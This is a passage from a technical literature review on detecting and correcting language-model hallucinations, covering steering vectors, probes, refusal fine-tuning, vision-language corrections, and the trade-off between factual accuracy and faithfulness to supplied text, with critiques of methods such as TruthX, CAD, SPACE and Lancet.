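*Detection Without Correction*, from April 2026, reports no corrected answers in any of 42 combinations of model and strength. *Readable but Not Controllable*, from July 2026, reports no reliable benefit in 16 combinations of model and medical dataset. Both differ from *HACK* in several ways at once:

| | *HACK* | *Detection Without Correction* | *Readable but Not Controllable* |
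|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Seven, 117 million to 7 billion | Four, 7 to 8 billion, three of them medical |
| Questions | Trivia and search queries | 500 trivia questions | Medical exams and research |
| Errors | HK+ and HK- separately | All together | All together |
| Edit | 48 attention heads | Residual stream, one layer and one position | Feed-forward activations in one layer |
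| Comparison | None with random edits | None with random edits | Random neurons, unrelated directions, zero strength |

The mix of errors explains part of the disagreement with *Detection Without Correction*. That study did not use altered prompts to induce errors on questions the models could answer, so its errors were probably mostly HK- errors, with some from the middle range. Its smallest model, GPT-2 Small, answered only 13% of the questions correctly and presumably lacked most of the facts. Also, only half of the study's 42 combinations can have pushed towards right answers, because the researchers moved the hidden states both ways along the probe's direction.

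Even so, a result of exactly zero is surprising. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, got about 180 questions wrong. Steering corrected 5% of HK- errors in *HACK*, and the same rate here would have corrected nine. Repeating the test with random sampling also produced no corrections, although a model that samples should answer some of its missed questions correctly by luck, even if steering does nothing. Zero corrections under sampling would make more sense if steering garbled the answers or the scoring had a fault. The paper doesn't report how steering affected answers that were already right, which would help show whether the steering was too strong.

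In *HACK*, too, editing the residual stream corrected no wrong answers. The edit was evidently too strong, because no answer that had been right stayed right. The two failures therefore suggest that a fixed vector is hard to apply to the residual stream, but they don't show that steering fails elsewhere.

*Readable but Not Controllable* has better controls. Editing the neurons most associated with hallucination shifted the models' output by 0.012 on the study's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.0096. Stronger edits did not make right answers more likely, and none of the 16 comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

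Some of those comparisons were unlikely to detect an effect. Llama gave only 89 wrong answers on one dataset, and the researchers tested steering on a fifth of the data, so steering had only about 18 errors to correct. Two of the medical models may also have had little relevant knowledge. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA got 71% of the questions wrong on MedMCQA, a four-option test on which guessing would get 75% wrong. Llama got only 22% wrong on the same test, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

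The signal may also have been less readable than the title implies. Meditron's probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on the four datasets combined, but only 0.61 and 0.58 within the two exam datasets. The share of wrong answers ranged from 5% on one dataset to 74% on another, so a probe could score well by recognising which dataset a question came from. If the steering directions were derived from the combined data, they may also have captured this difference between datasets. Llama's probe had much higher AUROCs within the exam datasets, 0.86 and 0.79, so for that model the signal was readable but did not give control.

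*Readable but Not Controllable* and *HACK* may not contradict each other. *Readable but Not Controllable* compares a targeted edit with a random one, while *HACK* reports only the targeted edit's results. If random heads had corrected 10% of the HK+ errors in *HACK*, both studies would point to a small advantage for targeting. Other work suggests that this advantage would be unreliable. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's weights and the difference of averages. None consistently improved success on held-out questions, although the tests were small.

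A fixed vector also makes the same edit for every question, and even an edit made for one question often fails. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) used prompts that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly only some of the time. Copying a hidden state from a correct run into a run of the same prompt that was going wrong corrected 8 of 24 runs (33%) at the best layer. A state from a correct run of a different prompt corrected 12.5%, and sampling again gave a right answer 10.4% of the time.

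Spoiling a correct run was easier than fixing a wrong one, with a state from a wrong run spoiling up to 87.5% of correct runs. Akarlar also argues that a correction has to continue over several tokens, but the evidence for this is weak. The paper reports success rates of 12.5%, 29.2% and 33.3% for what appears to be the same single-token edit, a spread as large as the improvement from editing four tokens. Each test had only 24 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, resampling or an unrelated edit fixes about one in ten errors, and that baseline is large enough to matter when steering corrects 13% to 21%.

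## Using a correction learned from one type of error on another

Simhi and colleagues used each steering vector only on its own type of error, so their experiments don't show whether a correction for one type works on another. The most direct test of this on factual questions comes from Cheang and colleagues, who trained a model to refuse questions that had produced one type of error, then counted how often it refused questions that had produced another.

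### Training a model to refuse one type of error

The experiment separates associated errors, where blocking attention to the subject changes the model's output a lot, from unassociated errors, where it changes the output less. The researchers fine-tuned one version of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 unassociated errors, with each wrong answer replaced by a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. They fine-tuned a second version the same way on 1,000 associated errors and 1,000 correct answers. They then tested both versions on 200 examples each of unassociated errors, associated errors and correct answers.

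After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of the questions behind unassociated errors, 28% of those behind associated errors (56 of 200) and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly (59 of 200). Because the last two rates are so close, the 28% reflects a greater tendency to refuse in general rather than partial transfer to associated errors. With samples of this size, the true refusal rate could still be up to about seven points higher for associated errors than for correct answers.

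This failure would not be visible in the overall error rate. At the reported refusal rates, Llama would still give about 2,470 of its 3,506 correct answers, 1,010 of its 1,406 associated errors and 1,330 of its 7,381 unassociated errors. The error rate among answered questions would fall from 71% to 49%. But there would still be about 29 associated errors for every 71 correct answers, and associated errors would make up 43% of all errors, up from 16%.

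Training on associated errors worked poorly even for associated errors. The model refused 33% of them and 23.5% of unassociated errors. Judging the 33% again requires the refusal rate for correct answers, which Cheang and colleagues plot but do not discuss. If the model also refused about a third of correct answers, it had not learned to tell wrong answers from correct ones.

This result doesn't apply directly to steering, because the researchers used QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add to the output of every attention and feed-forward module. QLoRA's changes can affect each question differently, whereas a fixed steering vector makes the same edit every time. If the more flexible method could not extend refusals from one type to the other, a fixed vector seems unlikely to do better. However, the experiment did not test steering toward right answers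 instead of refusals.

The distinction between associated and unassociated errors also doesn't match the one between HK+ and HK- errors, because a model can give an associated answer whether or not it has the right fact. The questions covered only people's parents, spouses and birth dates, and the main results are for one model, although the researchers report similar patterns for Mistral-7B. The experiment shows that a fix can fail to transfer between two types of factual error, but not whether a fix for HK+ errors would transfer to HK- errors.

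### Why associated errors resemble correct answers

Cheang and colleagues attribute the failure to how the model produces each kind of answer. They argue that associated errors come from the same recall process as correct answers, in which information about the subject moves to the final position. A model that wrongly gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace draws on what it learned about him, as it would if it correctly said he studied there. For an obscure person, little information about the subject reaches the final position, and the model produces a plausible answer from the wording of the prompt.

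Several measurements fit this account. In Llama's middle layers, the subject's hidden-state vectors were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, while those for associated errors were about the same length as for correct answers. The researchers also compared hidden states at the final position using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In early layers, the similarity within every group was about 0.9. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors.

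The hidden states of unassociated errors stay fairly close together, probably because they mostly reflect the shared wording of the prompts. A change that makes the model refuse some of these errors can therefore work on others. Associated errors are scattered among the correct answers, so there is no common feature that training can link to refusal. The silhouette coefficient measures how well two groups separate, and a value near zero means that they overlap. It was 0.40 for unassociated errors against correct answers and 0.002 for associated errors against correct answers.

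The sorting method guarantees part of this pattern because it classifies errors as associated when they depend on attention to the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a separate check, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the final position. Both changes strongly affected the output for associated errors and correct answers. But this check isn't fully independent of the sorting method, because an answer selected for depending on the subject should change under any method that destroys information about the subject.

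Detection shows the same contrast. The researchers trained and tested detectors separately for each type of error, always against correct answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama, where 0.5 is chance:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
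| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

A subject's page views alone detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the hidden states do, so a probe that seems to detect false answers may instead be detecting obscure subjects. For associated errors, the answer's probability doesn't help with detection, because the model assigns these errors about the same probability as correct answers.

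At one threshold, the probe on the last token caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. Refusal training on unassociated errors caught a similar share, 82%, but lost 29.5% of correct answers. Most of that loss therefore seems to come from the training method rather than from difficulty in telling unassociated errors from correct answers. Using the probe to decide when to refuse would probably have kept more correct answers. For associated errors, a probe trained on them caught only 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, so it would not help much.

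Detectors trained only on unassociated errors reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on that type, while those trained on both types reached about 0.8. The drop could come from negative transfer from associated errors or from having fewer unassociated examples, since the total number of errors in the training set stayed at 1,000. Adding associated errors without removing any unassociated ones would separate the two effects.

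An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), concluded that associated errors leave "no internal cues" to distinguish them from correct answers. The later version changes this to "limited internal cues", which fits the data better. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about whether an association has led to a false answer. That information may be too weak, or vary too much between subjects, for a single correction to use.

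### Two sources of evidence for a probe

A probe can also fail to transfer because it relies on different evidence for different answers. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four question-answering datasets. They trained probes to judge whether an answer was a hallucination, then blocked attention to the question's most important words, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?"

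If the probe's prediction changed, they called the example question-anchored, because the prediction had depended on information flowing from the question to the answer. If it stayed the same, they called the example answer-anchored. Grouping examples this way guarantees some difference between the groups, so the researchers ran two further tests. One replaced the subject of the question with one from another question, and the other removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. Both changes affected the prediction much more for question-anchored examples. For answer-anchored examples, the probe could apparently classify the answer without information from the question.

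The division between question-anchored and answer-anchored examples is related to what the model knows. Models were right more often on question-anchored examples, which also tended to concern better-known people and things than answer-anchored examples did. Answer-anchored examples may therefore overlap with HK- and unassociated errors. The categories still differ, because Luo and colleagues classify examples by the evidence a probe uses, and either group can include both right and wrong answers.

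They then trained a separate probe for each group. A third probe estimated which group an example belonged to and weighted the other two accordingly. The table compares this arrangement with simpler ones, using AUROC for Llama-3-8B:

| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Two ordinary probes, weighted | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
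| Two specialised probes, weighted | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Two specialised probes, chosen at random | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The last row is the most relevant to transfer. Choosing a probe at random often sends an example to the probe trained on the other group, and this performed worse than using one ordinary probe on all four datasets. Part of the drop may occur because the two probes give scores on different scales, in which case mixing them at random would disturb the ranking even if each probe were accurate. Testing each specialised probe only on the other group would avoid this problem.

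The answer-anchored pathway may also make steering harder. Its evidence comes from the answer, which doesn't exist until the model has written it. *HACK* builds its steering vectors from hidden states at the end of the answer, so they may contain some of this evidence. When the software adds such a vector before the answer begins, that part of the vector may have no useful effect. If answer-anchored evidence is more common for obscure subjects, the problem would be worse for HK- errors. This is only an inference from the detection results, since Luo and colleagues did not try to correct any answers.

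### Certain errors despite knowledge

Errors that a model makes with high certainty, despite having the fact, raise a similar question. Most HK+ errors aren't certain ones, so a method developed on HK+ errors in general might miss them. To measure this, Simhi and colleagues introduced the CM-Score. If $\mathcal C$ is the set of certain errors despite knowledge and $\mathcal M$ the set of errors that a method removes, the score is

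$$\text{CM-Score}=\frac{|\mathcal M\cap\mathcal C|}{|\mathcal C|}.$$

For example, suppose a model makes 100 HK+ errors, 20 of them certain, and a method removes 64 of the 80 other errors but only 2 of the 20 certain ones. The method removes 66% of the errors overall, but its CM-Score is 10%. The score has two versions, one for the strict count of certain errors and one for the loose count.

The researchers compared three approaches, mainly as ways to make a model abstain:

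- Certainty-based methods abstain when sampled answers disagree or when the entropy of the model's predictions is high.
- Prompt-based methods change the instructions. One asks the model to reflect on its answer, and the other, null-shot prompting, refers the model to examples that don't exist.
- Probe-based methods abstain when a linear classifier on the hidden state at layer 15 predicts an error.

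On Natural Questions, the certainty-based methods had high accuracy overall and on hallucinations in general, but a much lower CM-Score. The prompt-based methods had the lowest CM-Scores and the largest drop from their other results. The ordinary probe performed almost as well on high-certainty errors as on the rest. These results are averages over several models, but the researchers tried the prompts only on instruction-tuned ones, so the prompting results are not fully comparable with the others.

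Certainty-based methods do poorly partly because the test selects errors for their high certainty. They measure certainty differently from the procedure that selects the errors, so they could have done well, but that would have been surprising. The probe's result is more informative because nothing in the selection favours it.

Simhi and colleagues also trained a probe on data with many more certain errors, raising their share to 65%. This probe performed best, beating the existing methods by 1% to 5%. The small improvement suggests that the ordinary probe had already learned most of what it needed from a mixture of HK+ errors, which would be positive transfer, at least for detection. The evidence is indirect, though, because the ordinary probe's training data already included some certain errors. A cleaner test would be to train one probe only on uncertain errors and another only on certain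 errors, then test each on both kinds.

This seems to conflict with the finding that probes struggle with associated errors, which models also make with high certainty. The difference may arise because *HACK*'s certain errors all concern facts that the model can recall under a plain prompt. The model's hidden states may therefore still contain some trace of the right answer when it gives the wrong one. When a model makes an associated error, it may not know the right answer, so there would be no trace to detect. Researchers could test this by splitting associated errors by whether the model knows the answer (HK+) or doesn't (HK-) and training a probe on each group.

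The steering result is encouraging but limited. When a model is confident in a wrong answer, a probe can be used to make it abstain without finding the right answer, but a steering vector meant to restore the right answer has to overcome the model's strong preference for the wrong one.

### Crossed corrections in models that read images

Researchers have more directly tested corrections learned from one type of error on another type in vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt as input. For these models, a hallucination is a statement that conflicts with the image, such as one that mentions a tennis racket that isn't there.

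Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, learn a single direction $v$ from yes-or-no questions about images. They train it so that one classifier can predict whether an answer is right from the part of the hidden state that lies along $v$, while a second classifier cannot do so from the rest. The aim is to concentrate the information about errors in one direction and leave everything else alone. With $v$ scaled to length one, the basic correction is

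$$h'=h-\gamma\,(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

At a strength $\gamma$ of 1, this removes exactly the part of the hidden state along $v$. The full method also computes the output with that part increased, and favours tokens that score higher when the part is removed than when it is increased.

The researchers learned a separate direction for each of three types of error: wrongly claiming that an object is present or absent, misstating an attribute such as colour, and misstating a relation between objects. They then applied each direction to all three types in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. A test on HK+ and HK- errors would similarly need to apply each type's correction to both types.

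The paper draws inconsistent conclusions from the grid. Its discussion of the grid reports that each direction helped most on its own type and generally had only a marginal effect on the others, and infers that the types are distinct in the hidden states. Yet its conclusion claims "robust zero-shot transferability across distinct hallucination typologies". The discussion deserves more weight because it describes the grid itself, and on that reading, transfer between the types was close to zero.

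Other results in the paper show stronger transfer, but not between types of error. A direction learned from hard questions about whether an object is present also improved scores on easier ones by up to 6.4 points, but the hard and easy questions differ only in how the researchers chose the absent objects. A direction learned from object questions also raised LLaVA's score on reading text in images from 16.8 to 27.2. It is odd that such a direction helps so much with reading text but hardly at all with the colours of objects. It may change something more general, such as how the model uses the image or formats its answers. The paper compares the method with rival corrections but not with random directions, and that comparison would help to rule out less interesting explanations.

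Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, found transfer between images and text with a broader edit. They start from pairs of captions for the same image, one truthful and one with invented details, and record the average hidden state for each. From the differences within the pairs, they work out a set of perpendicular directions. Let $\lambda_j$ be the size of the differences along direction $j$ and $\tau_j^2$ the variance of the truthful states along it. The filter multiplies that direction by

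$$g_j=\left(\frac{\tau_j^2}{\tau_j^2+\lambda_j}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The filter shrinks a direction more when invented details cause larger changes along it, relative to normal variation. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how sharply the direction shrinks. In the transfer test, $\alpha$ was 40, so a direction with $\lambda_j$ equal to 1% of $\tau_j^2$ kept about 67% of its size, while one with $\lambda_j$ equal to $\tau_j^2$ shrank almost to zero. The filter is built into the feed-forward weights, so the edited model runs at its usual speed.

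The experiments tested transfer in both directions on Gemma3-4B-it. The filter used for the caption results below was derived from HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated text, and the one used for the TruthfulQA results was derived from image captions.

| Edit | Captions with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that are invented | TruthfulQA: best answer ranked first | TruthfulQA: probability on true answers |
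|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 8.0% | 24.8% | 43.2% |
| Nullu | 28.4% | 7.3% | 24.4% | 41.5% |
| Filter | 26.6% | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.0% |

Nullu, an earlier method, removes the few strongest directions completely instead of shrinking all of them by different amounts. It helped with captions but slightly lowered both scores on TruthfulQA. Transfer can therefore depend on the form of the edit as well as on the types of error.

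The filter seems to do more than shrink hidden states uniformly. In a separate captioning test with another model, MiniGPT-4, 23% of captions contained an invented object before any correction. Shrinking every direction equally raised this to 24%, and subtracting the average difference between invented and truthful captions, which is close to ordinary steering, lowered it only to 22%. The filter lowered it to 13%. Ali and colleagues don't report the same controls for TruthfulQA, the test that has to provide the evidence of transfer to text.

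Some of the improvement in captions may also come from mentioning fewer objects. When the researchers applied a caption-based filter to Gemma's captions, the average number of objects mentioned fell from 8.21 to 7.11, while the share that were invented fell from 8.0% to 7.3%. They consider this loss of detail small. But if both figures count the same mentions, the average caption went from 7.55 real objects to 6.59 and from 0.66 invented ones to 0.52, losing about seven real objects for every invented one. The researchers don't give object counts for the transfer test, so the filter learned from text may have caused a similar loss of detail.

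### Why the image results may not apply to factual recall

In these image tests, the picture usually contains the information the model needs, so a correction can help by making the model rely more on the picture and less on its expectations. The errors resemble HK+ errors, where the right answer is available to the model but it fails to give it. The tests have no clear counterpart to HK- errors, where the model never learned the fact and so an edit can't direct it to the answer. A closer comparison would include questions about cropped-out parts of the picture, which the model should decline to answer.

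The answer format also matters. Any edit that reverses a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question makes it right, whereas an edit can replace one wrong answer to an open question with another. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version also avoids this problem because the model only ranks prewritten answers. A correction could improve that ranking without enabling the model to produce the right answer itself.

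The two studies also differ on how much different types of error have in common, possibly because they used different edits. A single direction trained to predict one type of error may capture only what is specific to that type. A filter that acts on every direction is more likely to affect something that several types share, but also more likely to remove useful information. One could test this explanation for factual recall by applying both kinds of edit to the same HK+ and HK- questions. If only the filter reduced both types of error, one could judge whether the transfer was worthwhile by counting the correct answers lost.

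## Factual accuracy against faithfulness to a supplied text

Several studies report that methods which made a model's answers from memory more accurate also made it worse at using the text in its prompt. Two newer methods, SPACE and Lancet, aim to reduce both factual errors and unfaithfulness to the supplied text.

### Two older methods with opposite side effects

*TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) presents a method for reducing factual errors. It trains an autoencoder to map a model's internal states into two spaces, one for meaning and one for truthfulness. Further training finds a direction in the truthfulness space that leads towards truthful answers, and the method edits the internal states along that direction while the model runs. Across 13 models, this raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA by an average of 20%.

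Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, worked on the opposite problem. They gave LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model still answered that Argentina had won two. Their method, context-aware decoding (CAD), computes each token's probability with and without the document, and favours tokens that the document makes more likely. If $x$ is the question and $c$ the document, CAD picks token $y$ according to

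$$\tilde p(y)\propto p(y\mid c,x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid c,x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.8 and "three" 0.1 without the document, and "two" 0.5 and "three" 0.4 with it. Ordinary greedy decoding would still pick "two". With $\alpha=1$, the scores are $0.5^2/0.8=0.31$ for "two" and $0.4^2/0.1=1.6$ for "three", so CAD corrects the answer to "three".

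Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, report results for both methods on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. They measure factuality with TruthfulQA and faithfulness with PDTB, the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of texts labelled for how their parts relate to one another. The table gives both scores, along with the two parts of the TruthfulQA joint score:

| Method | TruthfulQA joint score | True | Informative | PDTB score |
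|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 66.9 | 86.1 | 17.4 |
| TruthX | 63.6 | 70.8 | 89.7 | 5.8 |
| CAD | 54.2 | 69.0 | 78.5 | 20.0 |

TruthX gained six points on TruthfulQA and lost two thirds of its PDTB score. CAD gained on PDTB and lost on TruthfulQA, both by smaller amounts. Its joint score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA fell because fewer answers were informative, while the share of true answers rose slightly. The multiple-choice version does show some sign of factual harm, as the share of questions with the best answer ranked first fell from 33.9% to 22.0%. But TruthfulQA questions come without a document, so CAD must have used some other part of the prompt as its context, which makes these results weak evidence about its effects in normal use.

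### How the side effects vary between models

Wang and colleagues also report results for Inference-Time Intervention, the head-steering method of Li and colleagues, on three models. Each cell gives the TruthfulQA joint score, followed by the PDTB score:

| Model | No correction | Inference-Time Intervention | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 57.6 / 17.4 | 59.9 / 14.8 | 54.2 / 20.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 54.8 / 26.5 | 56.2 / 17.3 | 50.8 / 33.2 |
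| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5 / 15.1 | 62.9 / 15.7 | 49.3 / 15.6 |

Steering towards true answers lowered the PDTB score on LLaMA-2 and Qwen2, but on DeepSeek both scores rose. This kind of edit therefore doesn't always reduce faithfulness. TruthX caused a larger loss, but it was tested only on LLaMA-2 in this comparison, so it's unclear from these results whether that loss also depends on the model.

Ordinary fine-tuning had more consistent side effects. Training on TruthfulQA lowered the PDTB scores of all three models, from 15.1 to 3.5 for DeepSeek, and training on PDTB lowered all three TruthfulQA scores. Part of the trade-off may therefore be a known effect of fine-tuning on one narrow task, which could occur between almost any two benchmarks.

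### What the PDTB score measures

The PDTB score is the product of three parts. Targeted questions test whether the model understands how events in a text relate, counterfactual questions test its robustness, and a third part measures whether its answers are consistent with each other.

| Model and method | Targeted | Counterfactual | Consistency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, none | 79.3 | 27.1 | 81.2 | 17.4 |
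| LLaMA-2, TruthX | 75.6 | 9.6 | 80.2 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA-2, Inference-Time Intervention | 64.5 | 28.7 | 79.8 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-2, CAD | 70.5 | 35.4 | 80.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2, none | 38.0 | 81.5 | 85.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek, none | 21.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 15.1 |

TruthX's score fell almost entirely because of the counterfactual part, which alone would have lowered it to 6.2. Inference-Time Intervention lowered the score in the targeted part instead, so the two methods probably have different side effects.

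LLaMA-2 does well on targeted questions and badly on counterfactual ones, while the other two models do the reverse. A bias toward answering yes or no could produce this pattern. If targeted questions propose a relation that holds and counterfactual questions propose one that doesn't, a model that usually answers yes would have LLaMA-2's profile, and one that usually answers no would have DeepSeek's. A model that guessed would average 50 across the two types of question, however often it answered yes.

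On this reading, the unedited models are not much better than guessing, with averages of 53 for LLaMA-2 and DeepSeek and 60 for Qwen2. CAD left LLaMA-2's average at 53. The product rose only because the two parts became more equal, so CAD may have changed how often the model answered yes without improving its understanding. CAD's gain on Qwen2 is more convincing, since the average rose from 60 to 66. TruthX lowered LLaMA-2's average to 43. A stronger tendency to answer yes can't explain the drop, because it would have raised the targeted part.

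Even a perfect measure of discourse understanding would capture only part of faithfulness. A model can misjudge whether one event caused another without adding an unsupported claim or relying on its memory instead of the text. Testing whether a factual correction makes a model ignore documents requires a document that contains the answer.

### Tests with facts in the prompt

In a closer test, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024, *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*) gave models altered facts and asked questions that depend on them. In one prompt, they stated that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German. They then asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the programme's creator is a citizen. The expected answer is "German".

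The table shows how often LLaMA-2-7B-Chat gave the expected answer after three or ten worked examples. The TruthfulQA column instead gives the probability the model assigned to true answers.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Supplied facts, 3 examples | Supplied facts, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 68.5 | 81.3 |
| DoLa | 60.8 | 52.3 | 66.5 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 54.7 | 51.9 | 67.5 |
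| TruthX | 73.9 | 26.7 | 32.7 |

TruthX had the largest gain on TruthfulQA and the largest loss on supplied facts. Inference-Time Intervention lost about 17 points on supplied facts with three examples, and extra examples reduced that loss only slightly. It gained almost nothing on TruthfulQA, so its result does not show a trade-off between the two.

These questions take several steps to answer, so an edit might harm the model's reasoning rather than its use of supplied facts. Bi and colleagues therefore also used a procedure that breaks each question into single steps and checks each one against the supplied facts. Accuracy still fell sharply, from 54.5% to 31.5% with Inference-Time Intervention and to 22.6% with TruthX.

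The researchers also found that every factuality method they tested lowered the probability of tokens from the supplied facts and raised the probability of tokens from the model's memory. This suggests that the edited models relied more on memory, although some of the failures were only answers in the wrong format.

The test's weakness is that the supplied facts are false. Some edited models contradicted the text by answering that the language of the US is English, which is true but counts as an error. The results can't show whether TruthX made the model worse at using documents in general, or only less likely to follow false ones.

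### How SPACE and Lancet try to improve both

Wang and colleagues propose SPACE as a way round the trade-off. The version published at the NeurIPS conference has a different title, *One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025). SPACE builds one edit from both TruthfulQA and PDTB, in four steps:

1. Run the model on questions from both datasets, each paired with a right and a wrong answer, and record the output of every attention head.
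2. Train probes on each head to separate right from wrong answers. Rank the heads for each dataset and keep those near the top of both rankings.
3. Group the recorded outputs into clusters, separately for each dataset, and find where the two sets of clusters overlap. The steering direction runs from the average of the examples outside the overlap to the average of those inside it.
4. Add this direction, scaled by how much the head's outputs normally vary along it, while the model runs.

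The third step is hard to reproduce from its description. If the examples come from different datasets and the software clusters them separately, no example can be in both kinds of cluster, so the method needs another rule for what counts as overlap. The published formula for the overlap also has no term for which answers are right. Although Wang and colleagues call the last step dynamic, their formula adds the same vector for every question.

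*LANCET* (Wang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) presents a three-stage method that acts on a model's parameters instead of its hidden states. The paper compares false answers to an infection that spreads through the network.

The method first looks for neurons that matter more when the model produces false answers than when it produces true ones. A neuron's importance is its weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the model's error changes with that weight. The neurons with the largest difference in importance become the "sources", except for those that also matter for PDTB.

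Next, Lancet maps how errors might spread from the sources. For each pair of neurons, it compares the correlation between their activations on false answers, $\rho^{\text{hall}}$, with the correlation on true ones, $\rho^{\text{fact}}$:

$$\text{HDR}=\frac{|\rho^{\text{hall}}-\rho^{\text{fact}}|}{\max(|\rho^{\text{fact}}|,\epsilon)}.$$

A correlation that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a ratio of 3. One that rises from 0.01 to 0.05 gives a ratio of 4 if $\epsilon$ is smaller than 0.01, although such a small change could easily be noise. An algorithm then groups neurons so that strong links fall mostly within groups.

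Finally, Lancet shrinks the weights. It sets those of the sources to zero and leaves the neurons most important for true answers unchanged. For any other neuron, the fraction removed is

$$\alpha_u=\alpha_0\,\max_v(\text{HDR}_{vu})\,e^{-\lambda d_u},$$

where $d_u$ is the neuron's distance from the nearest source and the maximum runs over its incoming links. With $\alpha_0=0.1$, $\lambda=1$, a ratio of 3 and a distance of 1, the neuron loses 11% of its weight.

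Both methods report large gains on both benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | No correction | SPACE | Lancet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, TruthfulQA | 57.6 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| LLaMA-2, PDTB | 17.4 | 26.1 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek, TruthfulQA | 59.5 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek, PDTB | 15.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2, TruthfulQA | 54.8 | 75.8 | – |
| Qwen2, PDTB | 26.5 | 44.6 | – |

The results show that one edit can raise both scores, but the comparison favours the new methods. SPACE trains on a fifth of the data and tests on the rest, so its edit draws on both kinds of task. Lancet uses PDTB to decide which neurons to leave unchanged. Of the baselines, TruthX targets only truthfulness and CAD needs no training. Neither the SPACE paper nor the Lancet paper reports a fairer baseline, such as ordinary fine-tuning on both datasets together or Inference-Time Intervention with a vector from the combined data.

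SPACE's gains were also much smaller on three further models, where the PDTB score rose by 2.1 to 2.4 points, compared with 8 to 18 points on the main three.

LANCET does not independently confirm SPACE. Four people worked on both papers, including Pengbo Wang, who led the work on SPACE, and Chenxu Wang, who led the work on LANCET. LANCET describes its comparison results as fresh reproductions, but they match those in the SPACE paper to the decimal. Both papers include the same implausible score of 7.5 for DoLa on one version of TruthfulQA, where the unedited model scores 55.7. The two papers seem to share one set of comparison results.

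Wang and colleagues removed parts of Lancet one at a time. On LLaMA-2, the PDTB score fell from 27.6 to between 21.7 and 22.8, and the TruthfulQA score fell from 67.8 to between 63.1 and 64.8. Each part seems to help, but every reduced version still beat the unedited model on both. Improvement on both benchmarks therefore doesn't require any one part of the theory about how errors spread.

### Where the theory falls short

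SPACE rests on the claim that the hidden states for factual answers and those for faithful answers overlap, and Wang and colleagues offer a proof. Call the two sets $A$ and $B$. The proof takes each set to be non-empty, closed and convex, where convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. It then adds a much stronger assumption: for every $v$ in $A$, every $u$ in $B$ and every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,

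$$\lambda v+(1-\lambda)u\in A\cap B.$$

This assumes the conclusion. The assumption already puts an equal mix of any factual state and any faithful state in the overlap, so the rest of the proof is unnecessary.

The assumption also implies that the set of factual states and the set of faithful states are identical. With $\lambda=1$, the mixture is just $v$, so every factual state is also faithful. With $\lambda=0$, every faithful state is also factual. No edit could then make a model more factual while making it less faithful, yet that is the problem Wang and colleagues designed SPACE to solve. Without the assumption, the sets may not overlap. For example, the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 on a number line are both closed and convex, but they have no point in common.

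The overlap could still exist, but the experimental evidence for it is indirect. The researchers plotted activations from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in a few dimensions and found that those for the two tasks overlapped in some places and separated in others. Points that overlap in such a plot may be far apart in the full space. For some attention heads, the probes for both tasks were accurate, but a head's output contains many numbers, and the two probes could rely on different ones.

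Stronger evidence is that SPACE did much worse when it edited every head near the top of either ranking, instead of only those near the top of both. But the worse results could also be due to the size of the edit, which grows with the number of heads. Keeping the total size of the edit fixed would help separate the two explanations.

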